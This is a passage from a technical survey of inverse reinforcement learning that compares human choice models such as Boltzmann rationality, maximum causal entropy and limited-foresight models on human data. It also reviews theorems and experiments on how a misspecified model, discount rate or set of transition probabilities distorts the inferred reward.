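Gambles involve one step, so they can't distinguish Boltzmann rationality from maximum causal entropy. The classic comparison over many steps is the taxi study in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which used location records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted the reward as a weighted sum of road features, such as road type, speed and the turns between roads, and gave each model the start and destination of a trip.

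| Model | Average share of the driver's route it predicted | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Maximum margin | 75% | 47% |
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | 77% | 50% |
| Maximum entropy | 79% | 53% |

The figure of nearly 80% that Rawat and Rust mention is the share of distance predicted correctly, not the share of trips. Maximum entropy scored highest on both measures, but its lead was small, and a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route predicted 72% of the distance.

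The comparison in the table also doesn't test whether drivers' mistakes follow the exponential rule. When the result of every turn is certain, the most likely path under maximum entropy is the best path under its fitted reward. The maximum-margin method also predicts the best path under its own fitted reward, so the two methods' scores differ only because they learned different rewards.

The log-likelihood does test it, since it depends on the probabilities of all the paths. It averaged −6.85 per route for maximum entropy and −7.91 for softmax over $Q^*$, so maximum entropy gave the typical route nearly three times as much probability. One likely reason for the difference is label bias, the tendency of softmax over $Q^*$ to favour paths with few branches. The maximum-margin method gives no probabilities, so it has no log-likelihood.

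However, maximum entropy treats similar routes as separate options, and the study didn't include a model that corrects for this. On the Swedish road data, models with corrections for overlap predicted new trips better than the same maximum-entropy model without them. So the taxi result supports maximum entropy over two older rivals, but not over nested or path-size models.

### Errors that stay the same

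All the choice models so far treat mistakes as independent. If we know the reward, maximum causal entropy gives

$$P(a_t \mid \text{everything the person did before}) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

so watching a person teaches us nothing about their next action. But people have habits. Someone who takes a slightly longer road to work on Monday will probably take it again on Tuesday.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model this by applying the exponential rule to whole policies. If $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following policy $\pi$, then

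$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

In this model, a person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who draws a bad one repeats the same mistakes. After each observed action, the model updates the probability of each policy by Bayes' rule. It predicts the next action by averaging over the policies, weighted by these probabilities.

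Suppose a commuter can take road A or road B, and the reward for A is lower by 1. For simplicity, suppose there are only two policies, taking A on 90% of days or on 10% of days, and score each by its average daily reward. The averages differ by 0.8, so with $\beta = 2$ the policy that favours B is initially $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, times as probable as the other. The chance of seeing A on the first day is then 23%. It rises to 62% after one day on A, and to 90% after four. Under Boltzmann rationality with the same $\beta$, the chance of A is 12% every day, regardless of which roads the commuter took before.

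Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector, where each vector produces a different policy. The training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then simulate 50,000 of these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This requires no human data if the reward is known.

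"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution" tested its model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's score served as the known reward. Each model had to predict a player's next action in three kitchen layouts and was scored by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gave to what the player did. Neither a model of an optimal player nor the Boltzmann model, here the maximum causal entropy policy, beat random guessing in any layout. The paper's new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which imitates people directly but needs many recordings of others playing the same layout.

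Boltzmann rationality's poor result is partly due to the players' pauses. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player did nothing. A three-minute game had about 1,200 steps, or one every 0.15 seconds, and people can't decide on a new move that quickly. The Boltzmann model treats each pause as a poor choice. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the pauses, its predictions improved, although the policy model and behaviour cloning still did better.

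The researchers also didn't fit $\beta$ to the players. At $\beta = 0$ the Boltzmann model is the same as random guessing, so a fitted $\beta$ should do about as well as guessing or better. They set $\beta$ to 10 because the simulated player earned almost nothing at any lower value. The experiment thus shows that a single noise level can't describe players who pause constantly and still deliver soup.

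A further check supports the role of the reward. A version of the policy model that ignored the reward and started from random policies seemed to predict as well as the full model, but it had mostly learned to predict pauses and did badly once they were removed. So in this game, it matters both to know what the players want and to learn their habits while they play.

Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a model that predicts better with a known reward will also infer unknown rewards better, but they left this for later work. There is some reason to doubt it, because repeated behaviour is weaker evidence of a preference when the model can also explain it as a habit. If the reward is unknown, a commuter who always takes road A may have a bad habit or may like the view.

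### Looking a few steps ahead

Maximum causal entropy also assumes that people plan ahead over the whole task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth vary with the situation. A pedestrian might think several seconds ahead on an empty road but consider only the next step when a car is close.

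The method learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network, the router, gives each policy a weight that depends on the current state, and the prediction is the weighted average of the policies.

The two computer tasks were crossing a road on foot (52 participants) and overtaking cars on a highway (47 participants). The reward was fitted in both tasks because participants' priorities could differ from the points they earned. The models were trained on some of the maps and traffic scenarios and scored on the others. The baseline was adversarial IRL, a standard method based on maximum causal entropy. In the table, accuracy is how often the person took the action to which the model gave the highest probability.

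| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: negative log-likelihood | Highway: accuracy | Highway: negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies by state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

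Varying the depth by state gave the best predictions of any method that learns a reward. It was more accurate than adversarial IRL by about 10 percentage points in the first task and 9 in the second, but some of that gain could come from having several policies instead of one. A fairer comparison is with the version that has the same policies but keeps the depth fixed during each episode, over which the gain was 3 points in the first task and 4 in the second.

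All the methods that learn a reward had poor log-likelihoods. Both tasks offered five actions, so giving each a probability of one fifth would score 1.61. Adversarial IRL did far worse, because its policy gave almost no probability to many actions that people took. Even the best of these methods barely improved on 1.61. The policies predict the most likely action well but estimate the probabilities of the others poorly. The parameter $\beta$ in the maximum causal entropy formula controls how probability is spread across actions, so much of the poor score may come from how the policies were trained rather than from the formula.

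Which model predicts people better can depend on the measure. In the crossing task, a simple rule based on the time until a collision was only 48.5% accurate, lower than adversarial IRL, but its negative log-likelihood of 1.17 was much better. On the highway, the rule was 79.4% accurate, the same as behaviour cloning.

A large difference in predictive accuracy came with only a modest difference in the inferred reward. For each participant, Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared the rewards learned by the new method and by adversarial IRL. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not much lower than the correlation between two runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so both methods could share the same error.

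It is also unclear how well the estimated depths reflect how far ahead people actually plan. On the highway, the change in depth near another car varied considerably between training runs. Limited foresight does have some independent support. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that on Google Maps, a model that plans ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit.

### Why there is no overall ranking

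No known study tests all five models on the same human data. The main comparisons cover these combinations:

| Human data | Hard optimality | Boltzmann | Maximum causal entropy | CPT | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of gambles | | yes | same as Boltzmann | yes | |
| Taxi routes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Overcooked | yes | | yes | | |
| Crossing and overtaking | | | yes | | |
| Paths round an obstacle | | yes | same as Boltzmann | | yes |

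Combining the studies can't supply the missing comparisons, because most tasks can distinguish only some of the models. A choice between two gambles can't distinguish LESS from Boltzmann rationality, because two options are equally similar to each other and so have the same density. Likewise, if the outcome of every action is certain, there are no probabilities to distort, and CPT becomes Boltzmann rationality with a curved reward. Road data that leave out uncertain traffic therefore can't test probability weighting.

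Averaging over people can also make consistent choices look random. Suppose half of a group always takes a certain gamble and the other half always refuses it. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0$ matches the group's choice frequencies exactly, but it treats everyone as choosing at random when nobody does. More generally, if people have different tastes and the model gives them all the same reward, their differences look like noise and lower the estimate of $\beta$.

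Such differences can be large. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked 23 students to inflate virtual balloons. Each pump earned 10 points but could burst the balloon and lose everything earned on it. The best strategy was to stop after 64 pumps. The bolder half of the students averaged 39 pumps and the more cautious half 18, so the overall average of 29 describes neither group well.

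Liu, Wu and Liu fitted a maximum-entropy model with an unknown reward to half of the data and tested it on the rest. The average log-likelihood was −0.89 for the bolder group and −1.40 for the cautious one. They didn't test a rival model, so these scores can't show whether maximum entropy predicts either group better than CPT would. The fitted reward also included features such as whether the balloon had burst at the same point in the previous round. A student who stops early after a burst may have become more afraid of losing or changed their estimate of the risk, but this model can only represent either as a change in what the student wants.

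A single experiment could test all five models if it had several steps, uncertain outcomes, some near-duplicate options and payoffs that the experimenter controls. For example, people could earn money by walking through mazes that have a few almost identical corridors and some doors that open only part of the time. Each person would need to play many rounds so that the models could be fitted to individuals and scored on mazes not used in the fitting.

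## How far a wrong choice model can distort the inferred reward

At the fork with four paths, a wrong choice model fitted people's behaviour exactly but led to the inference that they liked the left path when they disliked it. Some error in the choice model is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

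### Learning the choice model along with the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the choice model and the reward, so inferring both is not a safe alternative to assuming a choice model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

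If the choice model is unknown, every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because one possible choice model produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. Even someone who could predict everything a person will do could not rule out any reward function. Observing the person in more environments narrows down the reward only if we know the choice model, because otherwise, for any reward, some choice model still fits the new behaviour.

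A machine that acts on a guess about the reward function therefore takes a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward. Three useless explanations then turn out to be among the simplest:

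| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | They want nothing and act from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | They want to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | They get everything wrong |

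Any program for a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations come close to this minimum because we can write each one by adding a few lines of code to a program for the policy.

Simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If $p$ and $R$ explain the behaviour, so do $-p$ and $-R$, where $-p$ treats any reward the way $p$ would treat its negative. Someone who wants a clean rug and plans well behaves just like someone who wants a dirty rug and plans as badly as possible. Boltzmann rationality excludes the second explanation only by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward gives the same choice probabilities.

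The last step of the argument is a conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how much of each price is due to this bias and how much to preference. The policy contains the prices but not this division, and people's judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so a reasonable explanation needs information that the policy lacks. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

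Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which we cannot derive from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. A fixed choice model such as Boltzmann rationality is a very strong normative assumption.

### What counts as close enough

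Skalse and Abate study what happens when a system uses a fixed choice model and the model is wrong. Let $f$ be the system's model and $g$ the person's real way of choosing, both written as functions from rewards to policies. If the true reward is $R^*$, the person follows the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the system sees this policy exactly and learns some reward $R_H$ that reproduces it, so that

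$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if $R_H$ is close enough to $R^*$ whatever the true reward is. The system must also learn a close enough reward when its model is right, and the person must never follow a policy that is impossible under the model.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a machine has to choose between imperfect policies, for example because the best one is too hard to find.

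Each standard sorts reward functions into equivalence classes, groups whose members are interchangeable for that purpose. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change, in any combination, turn one into the other. The simplest is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, as in the example of the office bus. Over a whole trajectory, the amounts it adds cancel except at the start:

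$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. The remaining change moves reward between an action's possible next states without altering the average. An action that always gives a reward of 5 is then equivalent to one that gives 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss.

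Given these classes, a model is robust to a person's way of choosing exactly when it passes the check for the case where it is right and, for every true reward, the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one.

### Results for the three common models

In these results, Boltzmann rationality means softmax over $Q^*$.

| Assumed model | The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if | It also orders all policies correctly if |
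|---|---|---|
| Hard optimality | the person takes all the optimal actions in each state and no others | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | every action has some chance, and the optimal ones are the most likely | the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any positive β |
| Maximum causal entropy | the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | the person follows this model, with any positive β |

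Hard optimality is not robust to any misspecification. If the person favours a poor action, the inferred reward makes that action optimal. Even when the person is optimal, the system can't learn how the other policies rank.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer under the weaker standard. In the earlier example, the three ways to the kitchen were worth 3 for going round the rug, 2 for clipping its corner and 0 for walking straight across. Suppose a person chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. No value of $\beta$ produces these figures from the true rewards, but a system that assumes $\beta = 1$ can fit them with rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, and so correctly infers that going round is best.

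The same inferred reward fails the stricter standard. Suppose a machine must either clip the corner or take a gamble with equal chances of going round and walking straight across. Clipping the corner has the higher true reward, 2 against an average of 1.5 for the gamble, but its inferred reward is only 0.69, against an average of 0.97 for the gamble.

Several biases from earlier sections break the table's condition for Boltzmann rationality. If people want points but misjudge the odds, most of them build the stable tower even though the unstable one earns more on average. If people treat similar paths as one option, as LESS predicts, they choose a lone path more often than any of its equally good rivals, and the system infers that they like it best. People who choose by maximum causal entropy can also break the condition, because they may favour a turn that leads to many mediocre paths over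 one that leads to a single good path. The theorem covers errors that leave the best action the most popular, however irregular they are, but not a bias strong enough to make another action more popular.

Skalse and Abate ranked maximum causal entropy between the other two models in robustness. They found no intuitive way to describe the misspecification it tolerates under the weaker standard.

### A wrong discount rate

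All three models also need a discount rate $\gamma$ and the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the models is robust to an error in either, even under the weaker standard. This is troubling because analysts often pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The cause is potential shaping, which leaves behavior unchanged only at the discount rate used to calculate it. Suppose someone on a beach can go straight home, which is worth 0, or swim first and walk home wet. The swim is worth 10, and the cold walk one step later is worth −12. At the person's discount rate of 0.9, swimming first is worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8. With $\beta = 1$, they go straight home 69% of the time.

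Now suppose the system assumes a discount rate of 0.8. To fit the 69%, it needs a reward for which the swim plus 0.8 times the walk equals −0.8. Many rewards satisfy this, including these three:

| Swim | Cold walk home | Swimming first at γ = 0.8 | Swimming first at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | −12 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −12.8 | 15 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

The three inferred rewards differ only by potential shaping at a discount rate of 0.8, so the system can't distinguish them. At the person's rate of 0.9, the third wrongly makes swimming the better choice. Comparing the inferred rewards with the true reward at 0.8 doesn't help, because at that rate swimming is worth +0.4 under the true reward and −0.8 under all three inferred rewards.

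The damage depends on how the system uses the reward. If a machine plans on the same beach with the same wrong discount rate of 0.8, the errors in the reward and the rate cancel, and it goes straight home, as the person would want. The inferred reward becomes dangerous when someone combines it with a different discount rate, perhaps after finding out the right one.

Wrong transition probabilities distort the inferred reward in a similar way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward might give 1 point for each of these moves. Another might take away 1 point for the straight move and give 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they lead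 to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If nobody slips, stepping right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 under the second.

This result covers any model in which people care only about the average reward of an action, which Skalse and Abate expect to include almost all sensible models. The proof doesn't apply to CPT, which distorts the outcomes and their probabilities before combining them, but this doesn't mean CPT is robust.

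### Measuring the size of the error

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, and assumed that a discount rate close to the right one would lead to a similar reward. They later tested this with a distance between rewards called STARC, which works like the EPIC distance but also ignores changes that shift reward between possible next states without changing the average. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards order all policies the same way, and 1 means that they order them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which indicates that they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little reward, and a large distance means that the loss is large in the worst case.

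Skalse and Abate use this measure to prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the distance between the true and inferred rewards 0.5 or more in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true for any error in the transition probabilities.

In the beach example, if the system assumes a rate of 0.899 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward can still make swimming the better choice only if it assigns the cold walk more than +800. The theorem allows such rewards because it counts every function that fits, but most analysts would reject them as absurd.

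Another theorem shows that very small differences between a person's behaviour and the model's predictions, whatever their cause, can lead the system to infer a reward almost opposite to the true one. This holds for every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. For example, Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ predicts that a person who prefers one of two options by 0.01 will choose it 50.25% of the time. If a quirk lowers this to 49.75%, the system infers the opposite preference, at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward.

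Skalse and Abate admit that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because one could exclude tiny rewards. But the theorem still holds if all the rewards have the same overall size. Rewards of 100.01 and 100 are large, yet just as hard to tell apart. The argument fails only if we can assume that people's preferences between policies have some minimum strength. A machine that picks the wrong option here loses just 0.01. STARC doesn't show how small this loss is, because it rescales the rewards before comparing them.

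An error in $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, so it leaves the STARC distance at exactly zero.

### A tiny model error with a huge reward error

Hong and colleagues ask the same question for systems that maximise the likelihood of a finite set of demonstrations, and their first theorem is also negative. It applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any data and any limit $\varepsilon$, they construct a person whose KL divergence from the model is below $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every reward. The observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

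In their example, a person makes a single choice of a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. People with $\theta$ near 0 prefer small numbers, and people with $\theta$ near 1 prefer large ones. The system observes one choice very close to 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational except that, if their $\theta$ is below 0.001, the Boltzmann model's probability density is multiplied by a billion in a tiny interval around the observed number. Under this person's true choice model, the observation points to a $\theta$ near 0.

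If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, the quirk adds only about 0.01 to the KL divergence. But the person then picks a number in the interval only about 6 times in 10,000, so the misleading observation is rare. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the quirk at exactly the actions in the data, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

### A bound on the average error

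Their second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant $c > 0$. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model and $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour, then on average over data sets

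$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the states $s$ are those that the person visits. Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the squared reward error.

With unlimited data, the assumed model's average negative log-likelihood at any $\theta$ is a constant plus the KL divergence from the person to the model. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ minimizes this quantity, and because of the curvature, moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ raises it by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. The rise can't be larger than the divergence at $\theta^*$, because the divergence at $\tilde\theta$ can't be negative, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound. The argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which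 an analyst can check, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the person as well.

The guarantee weakens as the constant $c$ gets smaller. For a Boltzmann choice between two options whose rewards differ by $\theta$, with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing the better option. If $\theta$ is at most 1, $c$ is about 0.2 and the factor $2/c$ is about 10. If $\theta$ can reach 5, the factor is about 300. The bound is therefore weakest for people who choose very consistently, because their behaviour hardly changes when the reward gap grows.

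Log-concavity can also fail completely. Intuitively, it requires that once an action has become less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it doesn't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up from the centre is optimal if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The probability of going up is the same at $\theta = 2$ as at $\theta = 8$. If the other observed moves favour $\theta = 2$ only slightly, a small error in the model can shift the estimate to 8.

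Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the model error for two particular biases. If people are wrong about how their actions affect the world, the limit grows in proportion to the error in their beliefs. If they are short-sighted, it grows in proportion to the error in the discount rate:

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\tilde\gamma$ the assumed rate and $\gamma^*$ the person's. But these limits can be far too loose to use. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500. A model that guessed at random among five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

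### Gridworlds and a simulated moon landing

The formulas give little information about typical errors, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three grids of 8 × 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, a value the system had to infer, and stopping at a closer waypoint was worth 1. Lava squares trapped anyone who entered them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The system assumed that people followed the maximum causal entropy model with the correct risk and discount rate.

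For both biases, the reward error rose with the model error, but less than proportionally, and small model errors led to small reward errors. The KL divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. On one grid, the same misjudgement of the risk caused a much larger reward error than on the others, but it also changed behaviour more.

The next tests used the game Lunar Lander, where the system had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations at a time. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and another had not finished learning the game. Both sets produced the same pattern as the grid tests.

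For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues used the policy that imitated 10 players. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad wasn't in the middle. A system that assumes near-optimal play would treat the crash site as evidence of where the pad was. Hong and colleagues then improved the system's model of the players by mixing the imitation policy into the near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share grew, both the model error and the reward error fell, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

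This is encouraging, but the test makes improvement easy. Each step moves the model straight towards the policy that generated the data, until the two are identical. Adding loss aversion to a model of real people may fix one error but leave others that the first had been cancelling out. The imitation policy also blends 10 players, so the test doesn't show how well the method would infer any single player's goal.

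### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Skalse and Abate conclude that even mild misspecification can ruin the inferred reward, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people should lead to better inferred rewards. Their theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

The most important difference is how freely the reward can vary. In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the system had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition. In the beach example, suppose the system already knows that the cold walk is worth −12 and has to infer only the value of the swim. With an assumed discount rate of 0.8 it infers 8.8 instead of 10, and with 0.89 it infers 9.88. The error is 12 times the error in the discount rate, so it shrinks to zero as the assumed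 rate approaches the true one. If the system has to infer both values, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, and set partial identifiability aside as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Their own results on discount rates depend on it failing, because the harm comes from rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues hardly examine. Hong and colleagues do show that the condition can fail, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when it does could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

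Skalse and Abate consider the worst case. They call a model non-robust if the system could confuse a single pair of rewards, even if the model works for nearly all others. Hong and colleagues average over data sets and count model errors only in the states that the person visits. The two papers also measure reward errors differently. In the example of the 50.25% preference, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical on Hong and colleagues' measure but as far apart as possible on STARC.

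The encouraging evidence comes from rewards with one unknown, while the negative theorems allow any reward. Most applications lie in between, with perhaps a dozen unknown feature weights. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the reward can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition has nonzero reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. If the system in the beach example wrongly assumes that the cold walk is worth −5, it infers that the swim is worth 3.2 instead of 10, a much larger error than the wrong discount rate caused by itself.

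A theorem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers some of this middle ground. It assumes maximum causal entropy and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the method calculates how much behaviour changes when the weights shift slightly in each direction. Some shifts, such as potential shaping, don't change behaviour at all. The method ignores such directions instead of assuming there are none, and relies on other environments to reveal the weights along them.

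The theorem bounds the reward a machine loses by acting on the inferred weights, not the error in the weights. If the person doesn't follow the assumed model, for instance because the system has the wrong $\beta$, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the person is. More demonstrations would presumably not remove this error, since it depends on the person. The theorem also assumes that the system knows each environment's transition probabilities and that later rewards aren't discounted, so it doesn't cover the two errors that Skalse and Abate found most damaging.

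## Modelling the bias, learning it, or fitting the noise level

Suppose a hungry person is two steps from a kiosk worth 1 point to them and six steps from a café worth 4 points. They look only four steps ahead, so they never consider the café and go to the kiosk. A system watching them knows what the kiosk is worth, but not whether the café is worth 4 points or nothing, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If we ignore the cost of walking, it reaches these conclusions after one walk:

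| Assumed choice model | Probability of the true reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | about $10^{-13}$ | 30 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 6% | 2.8 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Person looks four steps ahead | 50% | 0.69 |

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. Under every Boltzmann model, the walk is evidence that the café is worthless, and a higher $\beta$ makes the system more confident of this. Under the model with limited foresight, the walk is not evidence about the café at all, which is correct because this person would have gone to the kiosk either way.

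An analyst who suspects such a bias can build it into the choice model or try to learn it from data. The easiest option is to keep Boltzmann rationality and fit $\beta$, so that the system at least doesn't give the behaviour too much weight as evidence about the reward.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people by changing one part of the ordinary Bellman equation at a time:

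$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

| Bias | Change |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raise each transition probability to a power and rescale, so that likely outcomes seem more certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by $e^{\omega x}$, where $x$ is the value of the outcome, and rescale |
| Prospect-style values | Replace gains with $\log(1+r)$ and losses with $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ |
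| Extremal | Count the most intense moment instead of the sum of rewards |
| Myopia | Lower $\gamma$, or plan only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide $r + V(s')$ by $1 + kV(s')$ |

They also simulated a Boltzmann-rational person. Unlike the versions described earlier, this person values a later state at the reward they will collect there on average, given their own future mistakes.

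The main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. Chan and colleagues computed the posterior exactly, so any difference in the results came from the choice model, not from approximation error. When the system assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$ for people who had some other bias, it did far worse than with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. If all 64 rewards are equally probable under the prior, its log loss is 4.16, so a system that does worse typically gives the true reward a probability below 1 in 64.

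The kiosk example simplifies one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A Boltzmann-rational person would go to the near reward only if it was not much smaller than the far one, so when a person goes there, the system infers that the near reward is not much smaller. But a person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't see the far reward.

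The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low discount rate and a short planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring myopia. These results are encouraging for anyone who knows roughly how people go wrong in a task. However, each simulated person had a single known bias, whereas real people have several at once.

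### When a bias reveals more about the reward

Chan and colleagues found that a system can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided that the system's model of the person includes the bias.

In the grid, a rational person walks round a hole to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. A system that knows about this short horizon can therefore infer the value of the smaller reward from the person's behaviour.

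The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where the system had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. With a planning horizon of 7 steps, the driver merged between two slower cars under all four weights, and the log loss was 1.38, almost the same as the prior's 1.39. With a horizon of 3, drivers with a high enough weight on speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The log loss fell to 0.69, as if the system had narrowed the four weights to two.

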